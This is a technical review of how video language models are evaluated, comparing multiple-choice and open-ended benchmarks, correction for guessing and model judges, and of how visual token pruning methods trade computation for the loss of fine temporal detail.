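Correcting for guessing also narrows the gap between the two main scores in *TimeBlind*. Gemini 3 Pro's score falls from 76.2% to 52% on single questions and from 48.2% to 45% on instances, so most of the original gap came from lucky guesses. The choice of score matters more for weaker models. Qwen3-VL-8B has a corrected score of 30% on single questions and 14% on instances, which suggests that it often detects part of a difference but not reliably enough to answer all four questions.

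Even without pair scoring, the small models do much worse here than on a general benchmark. These are their scores after correction for guessing:

| Model | Video-MME | TimeBlind, single questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 30% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 52% | 16% |

The number of frames doesn't account for the gap. Luan and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on *TimeBlind* at two frames per second, and its corrected score was 27%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, such as video length and subject, so coarse cues don't explain all of the gap. But people find the *TimeBlind* questions easy, and the gap is much larger than the one between Video-MME and the hallucination tests. This strongly supports the fourth premise for small open models.

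## Answer format and fineness of detail are different things

The phrase "coarse multiple-choice benchmark" combines two properties. One is the answer format, which is closed if the model picks from a list and open if it writes its own answer. The other is how fine a distinction the model must perceive to answer correctly. *TimeBlind* shows that a closed question can still require fine perception, since its questions allow only two answers and small models do badly on them.

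### Four kinds of question

| | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Which two materials does the person use to stir the paint? (Only one option names two materials.) | Which hand of the person in black wears a watch? |
| Fine | Is the person putting on a jacket or taking it off? | What does this character wear in the episode, outfit by outfit, in order? |

The paint question is from EgoSchema. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) uses it as an example of an item that a model can answer without the video. The watch question has no options that could hint at the answer, but "left" is a good guess because most people wear a watch on the left. Cores and colleagues found it in an older open-ended dataset. The jacket question is from their own benchmark, TVBench, and the outfit question is from Al-Ratrout and colleagues' study of television characters.

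How closely a model has to look to answer an open question depends on the reference answer and the grader, because there are no distractors. Suppose a clip shows a man riding an ox cart. If the options are a camel cart, a donkey cart, a horse carriage and an ox cart, the model has to identify the animal. Without options, a lenient grader might accept "a cart".

A fine-grained benchmark can use both open and multiple-choice questions. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on brief events, most lasting a second or less. It uses open questions where correct answers are easy to recognise, and multiple-choice questions with similar-looking distractors where free answers would be hard to grade. To get credit on a multiple-choice question, a model must pick the right option when the options are shown in several orders. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6% overall.

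### What the options add

Answer options let a model guess or rule out wrong answers. They also supply the wording and the level of detail, so the model only has to recognise the right description, which is easier than producing one. Researchers measure these effects by asking the same questions with and without options.

Al-Ratrout and colleagues did this with their questions about characters' outfits. Claude graded the free answers as right, half right or wrong. The second column of figures includes the usual correction for guessing among five options.

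| Model | Closed | Closed, corrected | Open, with half marks | Fully correct open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 23.3% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0 of 52 |
| InternVL2-8B | 38.0% | 22.5% | 13.0% | 0 of 47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.2% | 21.5% | 19.2% | 0 of 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% | 14 of 52 |

The three open-source models lost 18 to 25 points without answer options, and Gemini lost 12. Guessing accounts for most of this drop. After correcting for guessing, the gap is below 3 points for every model except InternVL2, where it is 9.5.

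The rest depends on how much a half-right answer is worth. If only fully correct answers counted, Gemini would score 27% and the other three would score zero. A person who regraded 20 of the answers disagreed with Claude only about whether some deserved half marks or nothing. The open-source models' scores come entirely from half marks, so they are the least certain figures in the table.

The two versions also test somewhat different things. In the closed version, the model orders outfits that the options already describe, while in the open version it has to describe them itself. The open results come from fewer than half as many questions as the closed ones.

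Unlike a multiple-choice letter, the free answers show what kind of error each model made. LLaVA-NeXT-Video and InternVL2 mostly failed by inventing outfits, while Gemini's errors were more often partial matches.

### VideoEval-Pro: 1,289 questions in both formats

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *VideoEval-Pro*, using multiple-choice questions about videos longer than ten minutes from Video-MME, MLVU, LongVideoBench and LVBench, another long-video benchmark. They kept questions with short answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove those that make no sense without options. They also removed questions that the model answered correctly in both formats when shown only a single frame. This left 1,289 questions about 465 videos, with reference answers averaging 2.1 words.

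All 21 models scored lower without the options, by 15.8 to 26.0 points. TIGER-Lab's *VideoEval-Pro* project page now also lists other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. About three quarters of the questions come from benchmarks with four options, so the correction below uses a chance level of 25%.

| Model | Closed | Closed, corrected | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 59% | 44.2% |
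| GPT-4.1 | 64.0% | 52% | 40.8% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 53.2% | 38% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.9% | 29% | 27.7% |
| LongVA-7B | 38.0% | 17% | 16.5% |

Guessing could explain nearly the whole drop for Qwen2.5-VL and LongVA, but it leaves 10 to 15 points unexplained for the other three models. Some of that remainder may be because the options helped the models in ways other than guessing, and some may come from strict grading. GPT-4o, the judge, had to mark an answer incorrect if it contained a hedge such as "possibly" or "I think", and a model that picks a letter can't hedge. The single-frame filter probably widened the gap too, because it removed questions on which Gemini 2.0 Flash had shown no difference between formats.

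In Ma and colleagues' results, the closed-score and open-score rankings of the 21 models have a correlation of 0.95. The clearest exception is Qwen2.5-VL, which ranks 13th with options and 7th without them. These results mostly contradict their claim that higher closed scores do not lead to higher open scores.

They also point out that open-source models beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on some existing benchmarks but trail them on open-ended questions. The choice of questions, or the number of frames each model received, must explain most of this reversal, rather than the answer format. Gemini 1.5 Pro already leads InternVideo2.5 by 10.2 points on the multiple-choice version of the same 1,289 questions, and removing the options increases the lead only to 12.1 points.

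### How much of the drop comes from grading

Piercy and colleagues offer a way to estimate the effect of grading. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash questions from six benchmarks with and without answer options. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, rated each answer given without options from 0 to 100 against the correct option's text, counting 80 or more as correct. Separately, a language model matched the same answers to the closest option, or to none.

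| Benchmark | Closed | Open, Claude as judge | Open, GPT as judge | Open, matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| Q-Bench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

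On EgoSchema, the model seems to lose 50 to 58 points without options, but matching recovers almost nine tenths of the loss. EgoSchema's correct options are whole sentences, and a free answer can describe the same events without covering every part of the sentence. On the last four benchmarks in the table, matching recovers between a fifth and two fifths of the loss. These are rough estimates of how much of the loss comes from strict grading, because matching can also give credit to answers too vague to deserve it.

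The pass mark matters even more. Averaged over all the systems and benchmarks in the study, the gap between formats is 13.0 points if an answer needs a rating of 50 to count as correct and 42.2 points if it needs a 90. A drop measured with a judge therefore means little unless the researchers report the pass mark.

Piercy and colleagues also tested whether options help a model find evidence. They used agents, which search a video in several steps, and in one condition revealed the options only after the search ended. The proprietary agent Gaia scored 82.3% on LVBench when it saw the options from the start and 79.2% when it saw them only at the end. When it answered without options, the two judges marked 58.7% and 53.3% of its answers correct. Across 18 agent-benchmark pairings, scores with late options were within 3.4 points of scores with options from the start.

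The options therefore help the model mostly at the answering stage rather than during the search. This fits the idea that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. But a model that sees the options only when it answers can still guess and eliminate, so not all of the recovered points reflect what it perceived.

### The case for multiple choice

Grading by letter is exact and costs almost nothing, and anyone with the model's output can reproduce the score years later. The score for an open-ended answer also depends on the judge, and Ma and colleagues note that the version of GPT-4o they used may eventually become unavailable.

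Exact grading can still be wrong. In one LVBench question, two options read "RACE TO RESCUE", and the answer key accepts only one of them. Annotators hired by Piercy and colleagues changed the text of the right answer for 313 of 1,530 LVBench questions. The program that reads the answers can also fail. Q-Bench-Video's official scorer gave a score of 17.3% to one run without video, while a more tolerant program scored the same answers at 50.8%, mainly because the official scorer rejected letters in brackets. Such mistakes are easy to correct once found, though, and the old outputs can be rescored without running the model again.

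### How far to trust model judges

Cores and colleagues chose multiple choice for TVBench partly because they distrusted language models as judges of open-ended answers. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B grade the same answers on three older open-ended datasets. The two models disagreed most on answers that Llama 3 had written without being given the video. On MSRVTT, GPT-3.5 accepted 23.9% of these answers and Llama 3 accepted 47.8%.

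The choice of judge thus changes how much the video seems to matter. On MSRVTT, the video model Tarsier-34B beats the blind Llama 3 by 42.5 points when GPT-3.5 is the judge, but by only 15.2 when Llama 3 is. Llama 3 may be biased towards its own answers, though it also scored blind answers from GPT-4o much higher than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 made odd mistakes too, such as giving full marks to a general list of desert plants unrelated to the video.

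The same experiment shows that removing the options doesn't remove coarse cues. Even when GPT-3.5 judged the answers, models without video got 23% to 29% of the open questions right. Shuffling the frames lowered Tarsier's score by less than 4 points on each dataset, which means few of the questions depended on frame order.

Those judges are now several generations old. Newer ones give consistent scores across repeated runs. When Piercy and colleagues ran the scoring three times, the standard deviation was never more than 0.65 points. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini differed from each other by up to 11.9 points on the same answers. As the table shows, Claude gave higher scores than GPT on NExT-QA and lower scores on EgoSchema, so no fixed adjustment could convert one judge's scores into the other's.

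Splitting the grading of long answers into smaller decisions may help. In *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a judge labels individual claims as asserted, contradicted or omitted. On 27,875 such verdicts, three recent judges from OpenAI and Google reached a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is substantial agreement, though the judges could still agree on wrong verdicts.

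Comparing the judge's scores with people's is a better test. *CineMME* (2026) had two experts and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, score 110 free answers from 0 to 10. The judge's scores correlated at 0.75 with one expert's and 0.66 with the other's, while the two experts' scores correlated at 0.75. The judge therefore agreed with one expert about as closely as the experts agreed with each other, but agreed less with the other expert. Correlation also can't reveal whether a judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient, the error that would distort a comparison between formats.

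Captions and other long descriptions are harder to grade because a correct one can take many forms. *CG-Bench* (2024) therefore gives its judge visual evidence when the text alone isn't enough. *VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges given the video generally did better than text-only judges given a detailed written description of it. The text-only judges' ratings of captions from the VATEX dataset were far from human ratings.

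But a judge that watches the video is itself a video language model and may miss the same details as the model it grades. When Waheed and colleagues had LLaVA-NeXT rate answers to LongVideoBench questions from 1 to 5, its average rating for right answers was only 0.45 points higher than for wrong ones. For fine-grained tests, grading against a precise reference answer written by a person is safer than relying on a judge model to grade from the video.

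### What format does to the argument about pruning

Open-ended benchmarks can also hide failures of fine-grained perception, because a model can answer some open questions from coarse cues. Multiple-choice questions can require fine perception if coarse cues aren't enough to rule out the distractors. Even then, guessing makes any drop in score smaller. Suppose pruning destroys the detail needed for a tenth of the questions, all of which the model used to answer correctly. With perfect grading, an open-ended score would fall by 10 points. A score with four options would fall by 7.5, because the model would still guess a quarter of those questions correctly. If coarse cues were enough to rule out every distractor, the multiple-choice score wouldn't fall at all.

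Replacing poor distractors is therefore a more important repair than removing the options.

EventHallusion, one of the fine-grained tests that Kim and colleagues use for pruned models, combines yes/no questions with free descriptions. GPT-4o did far worse on the descriptions, so format alone may make a large difference there. If a pruned model loses more on EventHallusion than on Video-MME, the cause could be the finer detail, the change of format or both. VideoComp allows a cleaner comparison with Video-MME because it also uses closed questions, though with only two options it softens losses more than Video-MME does.

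## How token pruning saves computation and what it throws away

Researchers typically test token pruning methods at settings that keep 10% to 25% of the visual tokens, a share called the retention ratio. The methods described here work on a trained model without retraining it. They use different rules to choose which tokens to discard, so they tend to lose different details.

### The cost of 6,272 tokens

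Most of the language model's computation happens during prefill, when it processes the video and the question before writing its first word. Kim and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

L × (4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm),

where L is the number of layers, n the number of tokens, d the length of the vector that represents each token, and m the width of the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. The first term covers the matrix multiplications before and after attention. The second covers attention itself, in which the model compares tokens with one another, and the third covers the feed-forward network.

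In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, L is 28, d is 3,584 and m is 18,944. The table shows how many trillions of operations it takes to process the visual tokens from 32 frames, before and after pruning removes 90% of them.

| Part of the computation | 6,272 tokens | 627 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications around attention, 4nd² | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Attention, 2n²d | 7.9 | 0.08 |
| Feed-forward network, 2ndm | 23.8 | 2.4 |
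| Total | 40.8 | 3.4 |

Pruning cuts computation by a factor of about twelve. *HoliTom* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same totals. *FastVID* (2025) counts operations differently and reports a drop from 48.8 trillion to 4.0 trillion, almost the same ratio.

At this length, attention accounts for only a fifth of the total computation, and most of the saving comes from putting fewer tokens through the rest of each layer. Papers on pruning often stress that the computation for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, but it doesn't equal everything else combined until n = 2d + m, or about 26,000 tokens, which is 133 frames at 196 tokens per frame.

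Token pruning cuts running time by less than it cuts operations. Sun and colleagues timed Qwen3-VL-8B on 64 frames. Keeping 10% of the tokens made prefill 10.8 times faster, but the whole run only 2.5 times faster, down from 3.5 seconds to 1.4. About 1.1 seconds went to work outside the language model, such as encoding the frames, which this kind of pruning doesn't shorten, so even if the language model took no time, the run would be only 3.3 times faster.

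Engineers can also use the saved computation to process more frames. Sun and colleagues gave the model 512 frames but kept only 12.5% of the visual tokens, the same number as in 64 unpruned frames. Its score on the long videos of Video-MME rose from 55.8% to 63.4%. Pruning can therefore add information as well as remove it, because denser sampling catches events that would otherwise fall between frames.

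### Spatial pruning

Spatial pruning ranks the patches within each frame, usually by attention in the image encoder. As the encoder processes a frame, it updates each patch's vector with information from the other patches, and the attention weights set how much each one contributes. The procedure has three steps:

1. For every pair of patches in the frame, take the weight of patch j in the update of patch i.
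2. Average these weights over all i to get the attention that patch j receives.
3. Keep the patches with the highest averages, and discard the rest or merge them into other tokens.

VisionZip, a method of this kind, ranks patches by the attention they get from a special summary token in the encoder, according to *HieraVid* (2026). SigLIP provides no such token in these models, so researchers use the average attention over patches instead. VisionZip then merges the leftover patches into evenly spaced ones, regardless of what those contain. In an example from *FastVID*, this blends the body of a guitar into the background.

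FastVID uses attention to choose 60% of the tokens it keeps. The other 40% are anchors, which it chooses by density. A token has high density if its nearest neighbours closely resemble it. The method multiplies this density by the token's distance from the nearest token of higher density, and picks the tokens with the highest products. The anchors are therefore typical of many other tokens but different from one another. Each remaining token joins its most similar anchor. If an anchor a absorbs k tokens b_1, …, b_k, it becomes

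a* = 0.6a + (0.4/k)(b_1 + … + b_k).

With eight absorbed tokens, each one contributes 5% of the result, so a small, distinctive patch that isn't chosen by either rule almost disappears.

FastVID merges tokens across time as well as space, so Kim and colleagues' classification of it as spatial-only is questionable. The method divides the video into segments of similar frames, takes anchor tokens from every fourth frame of a segment, and merges tokens from the other frames into these anchors.

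### Temporal pruning and combined methods

Temporal pruning compares the same patch position in neighbouring frames. If h(i, t) is the token at position i in frame t, the rule treats the two copies as redundant when

cos(h(i, t), h(i, t + 1)) > τ.

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and τ is a threshold.

HoliTom combines this rule with spatial pruning. Its threshold is normally 0.8. Within a segment, a position counts as redundant only if every pair of neighbouring frames passes the threshold. HoliTom then merges the later copies into the first. It places the segment boundaries where they make the most tokens redundant.

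Temporal pruning alone rarely removes enough tokens. At a threshold of 0.8, Shao and colleagues could remove about 43% of the tokens on MVBench but only 9% on EgoSchema. To keep only a tenth of the tokens, they lower the threshold to 0.65, which counts less similar patches as copies. A spatial step then makes the remaining cuts. It uses attention to rank the tokens that changed, and it groups the static ones into clusters and averages each cluster into a single token.

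*PruneVid* (Huang, Zhou and Han, 2024) also combines the two approaches, but it averages the similarity at each position over all pairs of frames in a segment. If the average reaches the threshold, it treats the position as static and averages its tokens over time. It then clusters similar tokens and, inside the language model, keeps those that get the most attention from the question.

A brief change can vanish in that first average. Suppose a patch looks identical in all but one of T frames, and its similarity to the others in the odd frame is s. The average similarity is then

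1 − 2(1 − s)/T.

If a patch is identical in nine frames of a ten-frame segment and completely different in one middle frame, its average similarity over all pairs of frames is still 0.8. A rule that applies a threshold of 0.8 to this average would therefore treat the patch as static. HoliTom's rule would keep the patch, because the two neighbouring pairs that include the different frame fail the threshold.

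### Pruning inside the language model

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) introduced FastV, which gives the language model all the visual tokens and drops some after an early layer. According to *Feather the Throttle* (Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy, 2024), FastV ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive from the last text token and discards a fixed percentage from the bottom of the ranking.

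This ranking can take the question into account, whereas attention in the image encoder is the same whatever the user asks. However, early layers rank tokens poorly and tend to favour patches near the bottom of the image. FastV also saves less computation, because the first layers still process every token. Removing 90% of the tokens after the second of 28 layers reduces the total from 40.8 trillion operations to 6.0 trillion, a little less than sevenfold.

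QViD, a newer method from *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* (Athi, Ankireddy and colleagues, 2026), also prunes inside the language model. It compares every question token with every visual token, ignoring their positions, and extracts up to 16 dominant patterns from the resulting table. It keeps the visual tokens that contribute most to those patterns.

### Plain alternatives

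Simpler methods can also reduce the number of tokens. Uniform sampling takes fewer, evenly spaced frames. Pooling combines neighbouring patches, much as LLaVA-OneVision already does when it shrinks each frame's grid. Halving a frame's width and height before encoding leaves a quarter of the patches and also reduces the encoder's computation. Frame selection picks whole frames, often for their relevance to the question, and loses whatever happens only in the others.

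An elaborate method should at least beat these baselines. At its 25% retention limit, DyCoke, another pruning method, keeps the first of every four frames, which is close to uniform sampling. In tests by Shao and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision-7B kept 92.6% of its average score with DyCoke and 99.7% with VisionZip at the same retention ratio. Choosing patches, as VisionZip does, therefore worked better than dropping most of the frames, at least on general benchmarks.

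### A worked example: a hand changes its grip

For example, a three-frame clip with a four-by-four grid of tokens per frame has 48 tokens. A person holds a cup by the handle in the first frame, by the rim in the second and by the handle again in the third. The hand fills one patch in each frame. Its tokens in the first and third frames are identical, and its token in the second has a similarity of 0.75 to each of them. The other 15 patches don't change.

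In each frame, the encoder's attention is highest for the face, followed by the cup, a lamp, a blank patch of wall and the hand. The wall patch is a sink token, a visual token that consistently receives high attention across frames despite carrying little information.

| Rule | Tokens kept | What happens to the grip |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial: top four patches per frame | 12: face, cup, lamp and wall, three times | Lost in every frame |
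| Temporal: threshold 0.8 | 18: all of frame 1, plus the hand in frames 2 and 3 | Both grips survive |
| Temporal: threshold 0.65, first copy kept | 16: all of frame 1 | Only the handle grip survives |
| Similarity averaged over all pairs: threshold 0.8 | 16: one average per position | Blended, two parts handle to one part rim |
| Inside the language model: top 12 tokens | 12: from any frame | Both survive if the hand ranks high enough in frame 2 and one other frame |
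| Uniform sampling: frames 1 and 3 | 32: two whole frames | Only the handle grip survives |
| Pooling: blocks of two by two | 12: four blends per frame | The change survives as a quarter of one token per frame |

The number of tokens a method keeps is a poor predictor of whether it preserves the change. Uniform sampling keeps the most tokens but loses the change completely, while pooling keeps only 12 and preserves a trace of it. The spatial rule fails because it ranks the tokens in each frame separately, so a change over time can't raise the hand's rank. If the hand had ranked fourth instead of fifth, the rule would have kept all three of its tokens.

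The temporal rule with a threshold of 0.8 works best here, but it keeps 37.5% of the tokens. At 10% retention, only about five tokens can remain, and the spatial step that follows could still remove the tokens that show the rim grip.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks what the person is holding, and the options are a cup, a hammer, a phone and a book. Every pruning rule in the table that keeps the cup leaves enough information to answer. A question about how the grip changes would reveal the differences between the rules.

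### How researchers check pruned models

Researchers usually test a model with and without pruning on several general benchmarks and report the share of the original score that the pruned model retains. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B with about a tenth of its visual tokens, *FastVID* reports 98.0% with its pruning method, *Tango* reports 98.9% with its own, and Shao and colleagues report 99.1% with theirs.

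FastVID reports results on MVBench, LongVideoBench, MLVU and Video-MME, and HoliTom uses the same benchmarks but replaces MLVU with EgoSchema. Sun and colleagues tested the newer PURA on only these five benchmarks. PruneVid is a partial exception to this reliance on multiple-choice questions, because Huang and colleagues also used VideoChatGPT-Bench, where GPT-3.5 grades free-form answers for detail and understanding of time, among other things.

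The percentage of its original score that a pruned model retains overstates how well it performs, because it isn't corrected for guessing. A model that only guessed would retain about 35% of Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on PURA's five benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B retained 84.9% of that score when PURA cut its visual tokens to 1%, averaged over the language model's layers. Corrected for guessing, that is about 76%, which is still high for so few tokens. The remaining tokens may summarise the videos very well, or many of the questions may need little visual information, but these scores don't show which explanation is right.

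Some pruned models outscore the originals. HoliTom raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average score from 58.4% to 58.8% while keeping a fifth of the tokens. Shao and colleagues argue that removing redundant tokens helps because they act as noise. They may be right, but the gain on MVBench amounted to only 16 of 4,000 questions, and there was no gain on Video-MME.

Implementation also affects a pruning method's score. With about 10% of tokens kept, Shao and colleagues measured 53.5% on MVBench for VisionZip. *FastVID* reports 44.4% when VisionZip removes tokens before the model shrinks its grid of patches, and 51.7% when it removes them afterwards. This 7.3-point gap is larger than many of the differences between competing methods.

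Athi and colleagues also tested QViD on hallucination and captioning, but only with images. Their video tests were MVBench and Video-MME, on which LLaVA-OneVision-7B kept 91.2% of its score with a tenth of the tokens.

With 64 of its 576 visual tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older image model, retained 90.4% of its average score on six standard benchmarks. Its caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell by 28%, from 1.087 to 0.782. The two losses aren't directly comparable, because guessing raises benchmark scores more than caption scores. But the caption score suggests much more damage than the benchmark average, which is why it is useful to test captioning as well.

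On HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions about images, the same model's accuracy hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. It was already no better than guessing, so pruning could hardly make it worse. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 58.1% when it kept a ninth of its tokens, a loss of more than half its margin over chance.

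## The same pruned models on coarse and on fine-grained tests

In April 2026, Kim and colleagues at KAIST and three other institutions pruned one video model in several ways and ran each version on general multiple-choice benchmarks and on tests they regard as fine-grained. If coarse tests hide the damage from pruning, scores should drop more on the fine-grained tests.

### What each method lost

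The model was LLaVA-OneVision-7B with 32 frames per video, and pruning left 20%, 15% or 10% of its 6,272 visual tokens. The pruning methods VisionZip and FastVID choose patches largely by attention within each frame, while PruneVid and HoliTom also merge patches that stay the same over time.

The multiple-choice set consisted of MVBench, Video-MME, NExT-QA, LongVideoBench and MLVU. The fine-grained set consisted of EventHallusion, VideoComp and VCG-Bench, where GPT-5 grades open answers from 0 to 5 on consistency, grasp of time, context, detail and correctness. For each score, the relative loss is

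(full model's score − pruned model's score) / full model's score,

and the performance drop rate is the average of these losses over a set. With 10% of the tokens left, the drop rates were:

| Method | Multiple-choice set | Fine-grained set |
|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | 7.36% | 16.79% |
| FastVID | 5.12% | 15.69% |
| HoliTom | 3.21% | 6.22% |
| PruneVid | 3.17% | 9.22% |

Every method lost about two to three times as much on the fine-grained tests as on multiple choice. The gap was similar with 15% of the tokens, where losses ranged from 1.3% to 3.2% on multiple choice and from 3.5% to 12.3% on the fine-grained tests.

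The fine-grained average mixes very different tests, and VCG-Bench alone supplies five of its nine scores. Averaging the losses separately for each benchmark gives a less uniform picture:

| Method | EventHallusion | VideoComp | VCG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | 23.9% | 7.8% | 17.5% |
| FastVID | 20.2% | 18.1% | 12.9% |
| HoliTom | 4.5% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| PruneVid | 13.8% | 3.1% | 9.9% |

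On VideoComp, which also uses closed questions, every method except FastVID lost about as much as it did on the multiple-choice set. Judging by the raw drop rates, much of the gap between the multiple-choice and fine-grained sets could come from open-ended answers and their grading. HoliTom's gap mostly does, since it lost 3.9% on EventHallusion's yes/no questions and 2.6% on VideoComp, close to its 3.2% on multiple choice, and its loss on VCG-Bench raised its fine-grained average.

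### Correcting for guessing

These drop rates aren't corrected for guessing, so they understate the damage from pruning. VisionZip lowered the MVBench score from 58.54% to 54.16%, a relative loss of 7.5%. Random guessing would score 27.3%, so the model's margin over chance fell from 31.2 points to 26.9, a loss of 14%.

Correcting for chance matters much more on EventHallusion's yes/no questions, where VisionZip lowered the score from 63.33% to 50.37%, a relative loss of 20%. If chance is 50%, the model lost nearly all of its margin above chance, which fell from 13.3 points to 0.4.

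The next table applies the same correction to all the closed questions, with assumed chance levels of 50% for VideoComp and 22.5% for LongVideoBench.

| Method | Multiple-choice set | VideoComp | EventHallusion, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | 13% | 27% | 97% |
| FastVID | 9% | 62% | all of it |
| HoliTom | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| PruneVid | 5% | 11% | 50% |

After correction, all four methods lose more on VideoComp than on the multiple-choice set, although the difference is small for HoliTom. Open-ended grading can't be the reason, and these results are better evidence for the argument than the published averages.

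The EventHallusion column is less reliable. By the earlier estimate, always answering "no" would score between 52.8% and 69% on these questions, so the unpruned model's 63.3% may be no better than a constant answer. A pruned model could also lose points just by saying "yes" more often. *ELV-Halluc* (2026), another hallucination benchmark, notes that models unable to tell true captions from false ones tend to repeat the same answer.

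LLaVA-Video-7B, a second model that Kim and colleagues tested, shows a sign of such a shift. VisionZip lowered its yes/no score from 69.7% to 45.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Losing visual detail alone would push the score towards 50%, so a lower score suggests the model had begun to favour the wrong answer, which is usually "yes" here. Pruning could still have caused this by impairing perception, since a model with less visual evidence may rely more on what the question suggests.

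Guessing has little effect on the free descriptions, because a model is unlikely to describe a rare event correctly by luck. LLaVA-OneVision-7B described 117 of 302 events correctly with all its tokens and 85 with VisionZip, a loss of 27%. This supports the conclusion that VisionZip did real damage, but 27% is a more believable estimate of that damage than 97%.

Pruning also caused substantial losses on some multiple-choice tests. VisionZip's score on the short videos of Video-MME fell from 71.2% to 61.0%, a corrected loss of 22%, close to its loss on VideoComp. On NExT-QA, where a single frame is often enough, the corrected loss was only 4%, so averaging the two made the damage look moderate.

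### Which differences are larger than the noise

EventHallusion has only 409 yes/no questions, so some of the differences between methods are just a few questions. A score of 63.3% has a standard error of 2.4 points.

With 20% of the tokens, HoliTom got 260 answers right (63.57%), one more than the full model (63.33%). With 10% of the tokens, it got 249 right, ten fewer than the full model, and also got six fewer descriptions right. Neither loss is clearly larger than the noise, so the EventHallusion results don't establish that HoliTom made the model any worse.

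Sampling noise is unlikely to explain VisionZip's drop of 53 correct yes/no answers. The drop is 13.0 points, nearly four times the standard error of the difference, which is 3.4 points even if we treat the two runs as independent samples.

The description scores are even noisier. FastVID got 92 descriptions right with 15% of the tokens and 95 with only 10%. Discarding more of the video probably didn't make the model better at describing it.

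### How much the ranking changes

The fine-grained tests change the size of the losses much more than the ranking of the methods. With 10% of the tokens, only PruneVid and HoliTom swap places, and they were just 0.04 points apart on multiple choice. With 15%, VisionZip and FastVID swap places, after being 0.08 points apart on multiple choice.

The order of the two worst methods also depends on how the tests are averaged. If EventHallusion, VideoComp and VCG-Bench count equally, FastVID loses 17.1% and VisionZip 16.4%, but in the published average VisionZip loses more.

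The fine-grained tests are more useful for separating methods that look equal on multiple choice. HoliTom and PruneVid are practically tied on multiple choice, but HoliTom lost less on the fine-grained set. The difference was larger on LLaVA-Video-7B, where HoliTom lost 5.3% on EventHallusion and VideoComp and PruneVid lost 14.7%. HoliTom's advantage is less likely to be luck because it recurs on this second model.

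FastVID's results need more caution than the others. *Tango* tested three of the same methods on the same model, also with 10% of the tokens, and four of its benchmarks overlap with those of Kim and colleagues. These are the shares of the original average that each method retained on those four:

| Method | Kim and colleagues | *Tango* |
|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | 92.1% | 91.1% |
| FastVID | 94.9% | 96.4% |
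| HoliTom | 96.6% | 96.7% |

The study by Kim and colleagues and *Tango* report almost identical results for HoliTom, and their results for VisionZip are within a point of each other. FastVID did worse in the study by Kim and colleagues than in *Tango*, and its own developers reported 98.0%. The attention score may explain the difference. *Tango* describes FastVID as using the attention from a single global query, which gives less weight to uninformative patches than the average over all patches does. If Kim and colleagues used the average for FastVID too, they tested a weaker version of the method.

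With 20% of the tokens, FastVID's VideoComp scores had already fallen to about 60%, while VisionZip still scored 69.5%. A small change to FastVID's selection rule brought its scores back to between 70% and 71%, the level of the full model. This sudden drop and recovery could reflect a gradual loss of detail, but it would also fit a model that had started selecting paragraphs by position, favoring either the first or the second.

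### Tracing the damage to sink tokens

To test what HoliTom's temporal step contributed, Kim and colleagues removed it and let the spatial step keep more tokens so that the total stayed the same. The performance loss on EventHallusion grew, and the retained tokens came from a few patch positions far more often than from the others.

Attention maps showed that these were sink tokens, which receive high attention in every frame, like the wall patch in the earlier example of a changing grip. They lay away from the centre of the frame, where the main objects usually appear, and one cluster was at the lower left. The name comes from language models, where the first token of a text often receives high attention although it means little.

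*Tango* independently found the same phenomenon. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, one patch near the upper-left corner had an average attention rank of 1.28 over 100 videos, so it nearly always ranked first. The two studies emphasise different corners, but both find that the positions are fixed.

The sinks probably come from the position embedding, a vector that the image encoder adds to each patch to mark its place in the frame. *Tango* found that in SigLIP, a few of these vectors make the patch's values unusually large, and the encoder passes those values on from layer to layer. The embedding is the same for every frame, which explains why the sinks don't move. Sinks can form differently in other encoders. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons that produce very large values in plain background areas.

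#### How sinks crowd out other tokens

Spatial pruning keeps a fixed number of tokens with the highest attention, so it always keeps a sink that ranks near the top of every frame. Across 32 frames, a single position can use up 32 tokens on a patch of wall, each replacing a token that might have shown a hand or a tool.

Temporal pruning happens to prevent much of this. Sinks tend to lie in the background, where patches change little between frames, so the temporal step merges them before the spatial step can select them. Kim and colleagues counted 384 sink tokens among those HoliTom selected without its temporal step and 66 with it, a fall of 83%.

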